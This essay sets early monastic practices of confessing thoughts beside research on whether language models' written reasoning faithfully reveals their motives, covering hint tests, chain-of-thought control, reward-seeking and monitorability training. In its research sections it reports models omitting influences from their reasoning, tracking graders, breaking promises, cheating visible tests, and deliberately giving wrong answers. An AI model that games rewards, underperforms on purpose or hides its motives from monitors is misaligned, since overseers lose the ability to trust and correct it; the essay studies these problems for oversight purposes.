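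Ignatius points out who benefits from secrecy, without claiming that reluctance proves where a thought came from. His claim is weaker than Cassian's but more useful, because it also applies to pride. A monk who feels sure he can handle a temptation alone is also keeping it secret, whether or not he is ashamed of it.

### Thoughts that did not seem worth mentioning

Neither rule helps with a thought that the disciple never considers telling. In another story in Wortley, an elder fell asleep during his evening talk, and his disciple sat beside him until late in the night, waiting for permission to go to bed. The next morning the elder had a vision of seven crowns that the disciple had earned overnight, and asked him what he had done. The disciple said he had done nothing. The elder took this for humility and refused to let him go until he said what he had done or thought. The disciple didn't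 know what to say at first, but eventually said that he had thought seven times of going to bed without permission, and had stayed.

This disciple did not want to hide anything. He had rejected the thoughts, and by morning it seemed to him that nothing had happened.

In a similar story, two monks could each see God's grace on the other. One saw that it had left his companion and asked what he had done. The companion was aware of no evil in his deeds or thoughts. The first monk then asked whether he had *said* anything, and the companion remembered rebuking a man for eating early on a Friday.

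In both stories, the questioner had a reason to persist, and doing so brought out something the first answer had omitted. Without the vision of the crowns, the elder would presumably have accepted that nothing had happened. Asking first is a good remedy for forgetfulness, but it works best when the questioner has evidence besides the disciple's account.

### The hint test

Researchers who look for omissions in a model's reasoning need outside evidence too. They get it from intervention tests, usually by planting a hint in the prompt. The basic version has four steps:

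1. The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They give it the same question with a hint that points to D, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, they conclude that the hint changed its answer. Otherwise they set the case aside.
4. They check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. Usually another model does this reading.

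The score is the share of changed answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model answers 500 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 100, and acknowledges the hint in 25 of those, its score is 25 per cent. The other 400 questions do not count.

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint and questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that a model trained through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned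 doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

The finding about length seems to conflict with that of Guan and colleagues, who found longer reasoning typically easier to monitor, but both can be true. Longer reasoning usually gives a monitor more evidence, but a model that has adopted a hinted answer may also need extra text to justify it on other grounds.

In March 2026, Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 per cent of the runs that contained one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than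 its size did. The low scores of 2025 are therefore not a fixed property of models that reason in text, and developers can apparently do much better.

Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5 per cent acknowledged) and to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user (53.9 per cent). Young had expected the lowest rates for two less ordinary kinds of hint, those in a question's metadata and those that exploit the grader.

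### What a hint test can miss

Deciding whether a model has acknowledged a hint takes judgement. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours D, says it will check for itself, works through the problem and chooses D. One reader may call that an acknowledgement, and another may object that the model presented its choice as independent. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods fell as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between studies therefore mean very little.

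The basic test also assumes that the hint caused every switch, but a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Young used the least random setting, which should reduce this problem. Guan and colleagues used repeated runs, which deal with it more fully.

Planted hints are also artificial. Young notes that Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish a model's openness about planted hints from the faithfulness of its reasoning in ordinary use. They found that reasoning was often unfaithful in ordinary use too, so the artificial setting is unlikely to be the only cause.

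For monitoring, the most important objection is that following a hint, unlike elaborate sabotage, takes no planning that the model would have to write down, so a score of 25 per cent on hints does not mean that a monitor would miss three quarters of all sabotage. Given that score, though, a developer should not conclude that something had no influence on a model just because the model's reasoning never mentions it.

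Young also found, by counting keywords, that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A keyword count is limited evidence for this, because a final answer is a short text for a user and leaves out most of the working anyway. But the gap is a good reason to read a model's reasoning rather than rely on the explanation it gives with its answer.

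### Could a model hide a thought if it tried?

Hint tests show that models leave things out, but not whether they could do so on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested this. The researchers took problems from existing exams and coding tests and added an instruction about how the model should write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words relevant to the problem. They built more than 13,000 of these tasks and measured how often the reasoning followed the instruction.

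The 13 models tested were very bad at this, scoring between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. They understood the instruction, since they often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking it and then kept breaking it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined as models reasoned for longer. It also declined with further reinforcement learning, and one small mathematics model's score fell by more than 90% during training. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Prompts found by automated search also increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

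This is reassuring about one danger, that a model might clean up its reasoning because it knows a monitor will read it. But OpenAI acknowledges that following instructions about style is only a proxy for hiding a plan, and that the test may overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to hide one. A model that cannot stop using capital letters might still manage to leave out one incriminating sentence. OpenAI also doesn't know why models have so little control over their reasoning or whether this will last, and later models have gained more control. It treats the test as an early warning and, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, publishes scores for its new models.

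### Omission without shame

Models often left an influence out of their reasoning, but they mostly failed when a user asked them to leave out a particular word. The monks would have found this combination strange. Zeno's visitor, by contrast, had full control over what he said and chose to disclose nothing for three years.

He kept silent out of shame and fear, but a model's omission can be explained without them. If training scores only the answer, the score does not require the reasoning to list everything that influenced the answer.

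The pattern of omissions also doesn't seem to fit shame. A monk hid what discredited him most, but in Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, which Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Results for other models are more mixed, and in some experiments models deliberately hid their aims, so nobody can rule out intent in every case. But a developer who finds an omission should not start by assuming that it was deliberate.

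This affects which of the elders' remedies are worth borrowing. Cassian's rule depends on the junior feeling reluctant, and a model that omits a hint may feel no reluctance. Zeno's patience would not help either, because the model is not working up the courage to mention the hint next time. The disciple with the seven crowns is a closer match, because he left something out that he did not think was worth saying. His elder, who had other evidence, learned of it by pressing him with questions. A developer can similarly rerun a task without the suspected influence, compare the results, and question the model about the difference.

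The warning about congenial elders applies to models too, but the developer is the one tempted, because it chooses the monitor. Scores can differ by almost 13 points depending on the classifier, so a developer could easily settle on the one that makes its model look most candid.

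## How can a performed disclosure be told from a real one?

Besides hiding a thought, a disciple could perform his disclosure to please the elder, and the practice encouraged this. Stewart observes that the desert monks reduced humility, their key virtue, to one indicator, the ability to speak honestly about the deepest stirrings of the heart despite shame. A young monk who accused himself freely therefore appeared to be making progress. Visitors also had a practical reason to seem earnest. Antony had a monk announce each caller as "from Egypt" or "from Jerusalem". He politely refused to see those "from Egypt" and admitted those "from Jerusalem", who were serious about spiritual matters.

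### The visitor who refused a mat

In *The Conferences of John Cassian*, an elder named Piamun tells the story of a young monk who visited Abba Serapion. The visitor dressed and spoke with great humility. When Serapion invited him to lead the prayer, he refused, saying he had committed such crimes that he did not deserve to breathe the same air as other people. He sat on the bare ground instead of a mat and would not let Serapion wash his feet.

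After supper Serapion gently told the visitor that, since he was young and strong, he should stop wandering from place to place, stay in his cell and live by his own work rather than on other people's generosity. The visitor was visibly annoyed. Serapion asked how a man who had just accused himself of every kind of crime could take offence at a friendly suggestion. Perhaps, he said, the visitor had hoped to hear the proverb that the just man is the first to accuse himself.

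The visitor risked nothing by accusing himself. His accusation was too sweeping for anyone to believe or check, and among monks it was likely to earn praise. In his advice, Serapion mentioned one ordinary fault that was plainly real. In Cassian's telling, the lesson is that confessing to incredible crimes proves nothing, and that genuine humility shows in how patiently a person bears what others say about him.

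### Confessing a dead temptation

The monk who took three years to tell Zeno about his passion confessed it again some time after he was cured. It no longer troubled him, but he wanted to test Zeno's discernment. According to Stewart, Zeno was silent at first, then told him not to be ridiculous.

The monk could have used the same words on both visits. They would have been true the first time and false the second, so a written record of the two confessions would not have shown which one was real. But Zeno had also watched the man struggle at his door on the first visit, and presumably he saw no such struggle on the second.

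One success does not show how often elders got this right. Monks had a reason to retell a story in which the elder passed the test, and an elder who believed a false confession would never have learned of his mistake.

### Writing for a confessor

By the sixteenth century some directors wanted the account in writing, which meant they could not see the person's face or hear their voice as they gave it. The best-known example is the *Life* of Teresa of Ávila, a Spanish Carmelite nun who wrote about her visions on her confessors' orders. She finished the book in 1565. Her position was dangerous because Spaniards remembered Magdalena de la Cruz, an abbess in Córdoba whom people had revered for decades as a living saint, until she confessed to fraud and the Inquisition sentenced her in 1546.

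Teresa first tried to explain herself by underlining the passages in a book on prayer that matched her experience and giving the book, with an account of her life, to a priest and a devout layman. They decided that her experiences came from the devil. She then gave a fuller account to a Jesuit, who thought they came from God.

Teresa's confessors influenced the *Life* before she began writing it. In the prologue she complains that they ordered her to describe her prayer and the favours she had received, but would not let her set out her sins in the detail she wanted. A reader therefore cannot tell how far the book's balance of sin and grace reflects her own view of herself. Even the complaint helps how she comes across, since it assures the reader that she was worse than she appears.

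The literary historian Alison Weber, in *Teresa of Avila and the Rhetoric of Femininity* (1990), argues that Teresa wrote the way her readers expected a woman to speak. She called herself ignorant and wretched, digressed and apologised, which gave her room to teach theology in a church that forbade women to do so. If Weber is right, much of the humble language in the *Life* was strategic, but Teresa may still have been sincere about her prayer and even about her unworthiness. People also choose their words for a listener when they tell the truth, so signs that a disclosure was shaped for an audience are poor evidence that it is false.

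Domingo Báñez, a Dominican theologian who examined the book for the Inquisition in 1575, thought Teresa might be mistaken about some things. But he was sure she was not a deceiver, because she spoke so plainly of both good and bad. He judged her good faith by her style, which is risky with a writer so skilled.

### What the directors' tests could show

Serapion tested the visitor's reaction to correction. This works best when the person doesn't expect it, because he has prepared his confession but not his response to advice. A bad reaction is weak evidence on its own, since a sincere person may be tired, or the advice may be wrong. A good reaction is even weaker evidence once the test is well known, because every monk who had read Cassian knew that he ought to take correction meekly. Testing people by provoking them can also become cruel, and Stewart notes that the elders were acutely aware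 that discipline could easily turn into sadism.

Watching someone's conduct over time is a harder test to fool, because pretending for years is tiring. Teresa appealed to this test when she compared the effects of her visions to jewels left in the hand of someone who had been poor, and said that everyone who knew her could see the change. Time can also correct a hasty judgement. Stewart tells of a prostitute who gave her earnings away as alms. Poemen saw repentance growing in her and was willing to wait, even as she took on more customers so that she could give away more. Someone who saw only that month's conduct would have thought she was getting worse. The test can still fail, because someone with a strong enough motive can keep up a performance for a very long time, as Magdalena de la Cruz had shown.

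Directors also compared words with deeds. Serapion's visitor said he was unfit to breathe other people's air but was content to live on their bread. A contradiction like that is strong evidence and doesn't depend on reading anyone's expression. But most of what disciples disclosed could not be checked this way. If a monk said that he envied a neighbour or that his mind wandered in prayer, his elder had no deed to compare this with, and neither did Zeno when he heard the false confession.

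### Deliberation after the answer is settled

A model's written reasoning can resemble a performed disclosure without anything like vanity behind it. The model may be almost certain to give a particular answer before it starts writing, yet still produce pages of alternatives, doubts and checks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "performative" when it continues long after the model has settled on its answer.

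A reader can't easily pick out such passages. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition geometry problem. The model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and should check. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally thoughtful, but the first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52 to 94 per cent.

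Du and colleagues measured this by cutting the reasoning into steps and having the model finish the problem 50 times from each cut. They counted how often it arrived at the answer it had originally given. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is the change in that rate:

advantage = rate after the step − rate before the step = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95 per cent confident that it had moved the rate by more than 0.1. On mathematics problems, only 1.8 per cent of the steps written by a small Qwen3 model met this standard with its long-reasoning mode off, and even fewer did with it on. With the mode on, the share of responses whose chance of ending correctly was above 50 per cent from the first step onward rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Du and colleagues conclude that long reasoning helps mainly because more problems are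 effectively solved before the response begins.

That conclusion seems too strong. A person who multiplies long numbers on paper gets the right answer nearly every time, so no single line of working changes her odds much, but she still needs the paper. Du and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a step in a logic problem can be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. A step with a low advantage is therefore predictable, but only sometimes for show.

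Their experiment with moral disputes is better evidence of reasoning written for show, because a model can agree with a suggestion without working anything out. They gave the small model 100 stories whose authors most readers had judged to be in the wrong. When the prompt made no suggestion, 58 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of its responses contained such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but usually nothing in it affected the verdict.

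Du and colleagues then tested whether other models could find the consequential steps by reading. Untrained judges did poorly, but specially trained ones did well on responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps that the stronger judges ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential, about as good as the noise in the measurements allowed. On responses that ended in a right answer, the figure was only 8 to 16 per cent, when about 72 per cent was possible. Part of the difference may be that a model often invents a wrong answer at the very end, which is easy to spot.

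This evidence all comes from small models, and mostly from mathematics. It also matters less to a monitor looking for cheating, since a written plan to cheat is useful evidence whether or not writing it down changed the odds of cheating. A monitor goes wrong when it treats careful-looking text as evidence that the model reasoned carefully.

### Setting the grader against the developer

Serapion's advice worked because it separated two motives that had produced the same behaviour all evening. A humble man and a man who wants to seem humble will both refuse the mat. Models trained by reinforcement learning pose the same problem. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that is honest because its developers want honesty will behave the same as one that is honest to get the reward.

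*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates these motives experimentally. In the paper's sense, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough to measure this, since a model can act on such a belief without mentioning it. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well either, because the model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. In one transcript, a model comes about as close as a model could to Serapion's visitor, reasoning that it should side with users because graders will reward that.

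Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides, describing a world where the grader wants one thing and another authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second on versions with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If the behaviour changes to match the grader's supposed preference, the model is tracking the grader.

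Højmark and colleagues put the two authorities in open conflict because their early trials, which taught models about one authority at a time, gave useless results. In those trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain coding style, decided that the leadership must approve of the law, and adopted the style. Open conflict between the authorities blocks that inference. To check the improved method, the researchers applied it to three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or the leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, though the model trained to please users often still leaned towards the grader.

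The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved snapshots) from one OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted the task done | Gap |
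|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looked very honest in one condition and very dishonest in the other, depending on what it believed the grader would reward. The same pattern appeared in a second task that put the model under pressure to falsify a report. On harmless questions of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models also followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on. Their preferences between users, leadership and European law barely changed, so it is unlikely that they had simply become more responsive to authority in general.

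The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. Højmark and colleagues also cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They still show that good behaviour in a test can depend almost entirely on who the model identifies as the grader.

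### How a manner spreads without being rewarded

A model can learn to sound like a careful reasoner even if no grader rewards sounding careful. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem contain a phrase about double-checking, and 60 per cent of those attempts succeed, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Out of 100 attempts, 30 successes would contain the phrase and 20 would not. If the model were then trained to imitate its successes, the phrase would appear in 60 per cent of its next round of attempts instead of 50. This would happen even if the double-checking phrase had not helped any attempt succeed.

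*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with the Price equation, which biologists use to predict changes in a trait's frequency from its correlation with reproductive success. In a simplified simulation, the reward depended on an action's quality, which was correlated with some trait of the action. Traits became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, closely matching the equation's predictions. A trait that was absent at the start could not spread, however strong the correlation.

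Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If a model makes 1,000 attempts spread over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 chances to help. If the attempts are spread over a hundred kinds, it gets about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even when it starts out very rare.

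This is awkward for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick. The prediction still needs testing on full-scale training runs. If it holds, developers should expect more reasoning that fits what a grader seems to reward, and should check for it more often as they broaden training.

### The directors' tests applied to models

Each of the directors' tests has at least a rough counterpart, though the best match is sometimes an unexpected one.

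| Director's test | Nearest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to correction | Setting the grader's supposed wishes against the developer's in two copies of a model | Researchers have no sign in a model that they can read as they would read a resentful face |
| Conduct over time | Comparing many runs, and successive checkpoints from training | A model that starts each run afresh does not tire of pretending |
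| Agreement between words and deeds | Comparing the reasoning with the action, and rerunning the model from each step | The reasoning may contain no claim that an action could contradict |
| Zeno's sense that a confession was empty | Measuring whether a step changes the answer, and examining internal activity | A predictable step may still be necessary, and signs of internal activity need interpretation too |

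Developers can compare words with deeds more easily than an elder could, because they can return a model to the moment before it spoke and run it again. The comparison also catches things that reading the reasoning alone would miss. In the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least some runs, the action revealed a motive that the reasoning did not mention.

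Judging a disclosure by later conduct is the method that carries over least well to AI. A developer can watch a model complete more tasks in an afternoon than an elder saw a disciple complete in a lifetime, but if the model can recognise a test, more tests of the same kind will add little. The elders relied on a disciple eventually forgetting that anyone was watching, whereas a developer has to create that situation deliberately by making the test resemble ordinary work.

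An elder could give some weight to a specific, embarrassing admission because it was painful to make, and the visitor's grand confession failed partly because it was so comfortable to make. As far as anyone knows, a model feels no such shame when it writes that it was wrong. A developer who reads an admission of fault in a model's reasoning should therefore check the fault itself and give the model no extra credit for admitting it.

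## Does disclosing a thought change it?

Moses, the elder in Cassian's second *Conference*, claims that "a wrong thought is enfeebled at the moment that it is discovered", where "discovered" means "uncovered". If Moses is right, disclosure is a treatment as well as a report, and the telling has already begun to change the mind that the elder is hearing about.

### Serapion's biscuit

Moses bases this on a story that the elder Serapion liked to tell younger monks. As a boy, Serapion lived with an old monk called Theonas. They ate together in mid-afternoon, and every day Serapion hid a biscuit in his clothes and ate it later in secret. Moses gives two of these small loaves as the proper daily allowance, so the boy was taking half as much again. His guilt afterwards outweighed the pleasure of eating, but he kept stealing and was too ashamed to tell Theonas.

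One day some brothers came to the cell for instruction. After supper Theonas answered their questions by talking about gluttony and the power thoughts have while they stay secret. Serapion decided that God must have told the old man what he was doing. He sighed, then sobbed, pulled that day's biscuit out of his clothes and laid it in front of everyone. He lay on the ground, confessed that he ate one every day, and begged them all to pray for him.

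Theonas told the boy, Serapion, "Without any words of mine, your confession frees you from this slavery." He was still talking when a burning lamp came out of Serapion's clothes and filled the cell with the smell of sulphur, which Theonas took as proof that the demon had left. Serapion said the desire to eat a biscuit in secret never troubled him again.

### What could have cured him

Theonas credited the confession, but several things changed in that cell at once. Serapion no longer had a secret to keep, which must have been a relief. Relief explains why he felt better but not why he stopped stealing, since a boy who feels better about a theft might find the next one easier.

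An outside view of his conduct probably did little for Serapion. He already knew that he was stealing and condemned himself for it every day. Theonas told him only one new thing, that secrecy kept the habit strong, and he heard it before he confessed. An outside view would have been more help to the monks Climacus describes who prayed fervently for people they lusted after, because they did not know what they were doing.

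Shame is a more plausible explanation. The same shame that had stopped him from confessing could keep him honest afterwards. Athanasius, the fourth-century bishop who wrote Antony's biography, has Antony tell monks to write down their deeds and the movements of their souls as if they were going to report them to one another. A monk would avoid doing things he would be too ashamed to write down. Antony expected this to work even without an elder present, because the monk would imagine someone reading what he wrote.

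Serapion had also committed himself in front of guests. A more ordinary explanation is that Theonas now knew about the biscuits and could count them.

The monk who took three years to confess his passion to Zeno told him in private. Nobody could have checked on the passion by counting anything, and Zeno gave him only a sentence of advice, yet the passion left him. So neither an audience nor surveillance seems necessary, at least if the stories are accurate. Both men had dreaded telling for a long time, believed that the elder already knew, met with kindness and expected to be healed. Any of these might have mattered, and because the two stories share them all, we can't tell which did. Monks also had good reason to retell the cures and forget the relapses. Paphnutius walked to his elder twice a month, which suggests that most thoughts came back.

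Cassian isn't entirely consistent about whether disclosure is enough by itself. He says that confession works without the elder's words, but then compares a hidden thought to the bite of a silent snake, which nobody can treat until the victim shows it to a charmer who can draw out the poison with words of Scripture. In that comparison, the victim has to show the bite, but the charmer still has to treat it.

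### When telling made things worse

Ignatius of Loyola found that confessing could make a worry worse. In the memoir he dictated in the 1550s, he describes a long, careful confession he made in writing in 1522 at the Catalan monastery of Montserrat. Soon afterwards, in the nearby town of Manresa, he began to fear that he had left things out. He confessed those things and got no peace. A priest told him to write down everything he could remember. He did, and the doubts returned in finer detail. His confessor then told him to confess past sins only if they were quite clear, but they all seemed clear to Ignatius. He thought of killing himself. The doubts ended only when he resolved never to confess anything from his past again.

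Theologians called this condition scrupulosity. Reinhardt's *How individual was conscience in the early modern period?* describes conscience in early modern Catholic moral theology as an act of judgment. A person with a scrupulous conscience could not judge because he kept inventing objections. Theologians regarded scrupulosity as close to an illness and treated it mainly with counsel in confession. This counsel differed from ordinary confession because the scrupulous person already told too much, and needed someone else to judge for him and tell him to stop.

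Many Jesuits defended a doctrine called probabilism partly for this reason. The Dominican Bartolomé de Medina had argued in 1577 that a person may act on an opinion supported by good reasons and wise authorities, even if the opposite opinion is better supported. Reinhardt explains that a penitent therefore did not have to work out which opinion was strongest, and that many Jesuits considered the doctrine essential for calming troubled consciences. Critics thought it was too lenient.

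Scrupulosity limits how far Theonas's remark applies. Serapion had one definite secret, and once he told it there was nothing left to tell. A scrupulous person can always find something else he left out, so each confession leaves him with more to confess. John of Gaza's advice to ask only about thoughts that stay and tempt helps only if the monk can stop himself from checking whether a thought has stayed.

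Confessors also worried that their questions might suggest new sins to penitents. Around 1210 Robert of Flamborough, a canon who heard confessions at the abbey of Saint-Victor in Paris, described how he would ask a penitent whether he had sinned sexually in any unusual way. If the man asked what he meant by unusual, Robert refused to tell him and mentioned only what everybody already knew to be a sin. The official Roman Ritual of 1614 warned priests against questioning people, especially the young, about sins they had never heard of, in case they learned to commit them.

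But confessors also had reason to ask direct questions. The elder got the truth from the disciple of the seven crowns by pressing him, and a priest who asks only vague questions will miss what a frightened penitent hopes he will ask about. Robert's compromise was to begin with broad questions and let the penitent supply the details. This protects an innocent penitent fairly well, but one who is ashamed can easily evade the question.

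### Foucault and Stewart on what the telling was for

Two modern scholars disagree about how disclosure affected a monk. In *Technologies of the Self* (1988), the French philosopher Foucault argues that it helped separate his good thoughts from his bad ones and trained him to obey. He begins with Cassian's image of a money changer, who checks each coin's metal and stamp before accepting it. A monk had to check his thoughts in the same way, but he was prone to deceive himself, so he could do it only by telling all of them to his director. Telling them sorted them even if the director said nothing, because bad thoughts are harder to say aloud than good ones. Foucault makes a similar argument about Antony's advice in The Montreal Review's *Writing the Self*, where he treats writing a thought down as a test that exposes the devil's traps.

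In Foucault's account, a monk had to keep the spirit of obedience all his life, even after he became a spiritual director, whereas a pupil of the Roman philosopher Seneca left his teacher once he could live well by himself.

Stewart sees a milder relationship, in which the elder was "the witness and encourager, but not the controller". He compares the elder to a midwife, because the disciple did most of the work. He notes that elders gave little advice and that Barsanuphius often refused to give monks a rule when they asked for one, because a rule would limit their growth. On this reading, it mattered most that the disciple stopped hiding his thoughts.

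Foucault's claim about obedience fits Cassian better than Stewart's account does. Moses introduces the biscuit story by telling young monks to accept their elders' decisions on every point, and follows it with the lesson that a monk should decide nothing on his own responsibility. Stewart quotes Theonas's remark about needing no words, but leaves out the lesson that Cassian attached to it. Stewart has the better case for the desert sayings, his main subject, because the elders there often decline to command. But he also ranks obedience beside humility as a dominant value of the practice, and a disciple could be ready to obey an elder who gave hardly any orders.

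Foucault's claim about sorting is harder to defend, at least from his example of Serapion. The boy had known every day that stealing was bad, without putting it into words, but he couldn't stop. Foucault also treats the spoken confession as the crucial moment, and contrasts this kind of disclosure with public penance, which he describes as theatrical and wordless. But Serapion wept in front of a group, produced the biscuit and threw himself on the ground, so his confession was much like public penance. The sorting claim works better for a beginner who isn't sure about a thought and notices that he would rather not mention it.

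Foucault admits that nobody could really tell everything. He adds that the ideal of telling everything turned whatever a monk could not express into a sin. Ignatius came close to this at Manresa, where he treated anything he might have left out as a sin still to be confessed.

### Experiments on people reporting their own thoughts

Elders asked disciples why they wanted something, but people are bad at answering that question. In 1977 the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence for this in their paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 people which pair was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice, and nearly all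 denied that it had influenced them when the researchers asked directly.

In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, such as "ocean" and "moon" for Tide. Averaged over eight such pairs, the prompting doubled the share of intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. But students said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead explain it with a plausible theory, often the same one a stranger would offer.

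These experiments are much like the hint tests on models. The people in the shop weren't hiding anything, so their omissions are evidence of poor self-knowledge rather than dishonesty. But the researchers asked them for reasons, and did so afterwards. People may report more accurately when they just say what they are thinking as they think it.

In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to test whether saying thoughts aloud changes the thinking. The studies compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it in silence. When participants only thought aloud, the correlation between speaking and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they had to describe or explain what they were doing, their performance changed, and on average it improved. Both kinds of speaking tended to slow them down.

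The likely reason is that thinking aloud voices what a person is already attending to, while explaining makes them look for something new, which then becomes part of their thinking. Explaining doesn't always help. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with experts' ratings (an average correlation of 0.55). For students who first had to analyse their reasons, the correlation was 0.11, apparently because they moved towards whichever jam they could most easily justify. Other researchers have found that even plain thinking aloud can interfere with recognising faces or solving puzzles that need sudden insight.

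A junior who told his elder that he kept thinking about bread was doing something close to thinking aloud, only later. If he also explained that fasting had weakened him, he was giving a kind of account that is often wrong and can change his thinking as he gives it. The pooled result also makes it less likely that putting a thought into words is enough to weaken it. If Moses saw a real effect, it probably came more from the person listening and from what the monk stood to lose. The studies are only weak evidence against Moses, though, because nobody in them was giving up a secret, and doing well at a puzzle is very different from resisting a desire.

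### Written reasoning as part of the act

A person who thinks aloud over a puzzle would mostly have had the same thoughts in silence, but a model working on a hard problem could not have had them without writing, because it keeps its intermediate results in the text. Suppose the model repairing the delivery-date function has written that it will return the three tested dates. By far the most likely next step is that it writes code returning those dates. If a researcher replaces that sentence with a plan for a general repair and lets the model continue, it may well write the general repair.

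Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, ran an experiment of this kind with a small coding model. The model had learned to cheat by passing the visible tests without solving the problem, while keeping the cheating out of its reasoning. Using its own reasoning, it wrote a correct program 12.0 per cent of the time. Without changing the model itself, the researchers then gave it reasoning written by a retrained version, and it wrote a correct program 47.6 per cent of the time, nearly matching the retrained version's 48.2 per cent.

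A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine what it does. Anwar and colleagues collect cases in which the two differed. During its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that an answer was 24 but gave 48, the answer that training rewarded. A version of OpenAI's o3 correctly solved ten questions in its reasoning, then submitted only five answers, two of them deliberately wrong.

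### Training the reasoning to predict the act

Anwar and colleagues found that further training could tighten this link. They wanted reasoning that would help a monitor even with misbehaviour that nobody had thought of in advance, so they did not train on a list of bad acts. Instead, they trained the model to make its reasoning as informative as possible about whatever it did next. The quantity they tried to increase is called conditional mutual information:

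I(O; Z | X)

Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and O is the output (the model's answer or action). The formula measures how much reading the reasoning as well as the prompt reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output. Suppose a model cheats in half its runs. If a plan to cheat appears just as often before honest work as before cheating, reading the reasoning doesn't help a monitor predict which will follow, and the mutual information is zero. If the plan appears before every cheat and never before honest work, the monitor can always predict which will follow, and the mutual information is one bit.

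To turn this into a reward, the researchers have the model attempt the same prompt several times. They take one output and ask how likely the model was to produce it after its own reasoning, compared with how likely it would have been on average across the reasoning from all the attempts:

reward = [log p(output given its own reasoning) − log (average p(output) over all the reasonings)] ÷ length of output

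Suppose there are four attempts, and the output of one is a single token. The token's probability is 0.8 after that attempt's own reasoning, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98 in natural logarithms. If the token had been equally likely after all four, the reward would have been log(1), or zero, because the attempt's own reasoning would have made the token no more likely than the others did.

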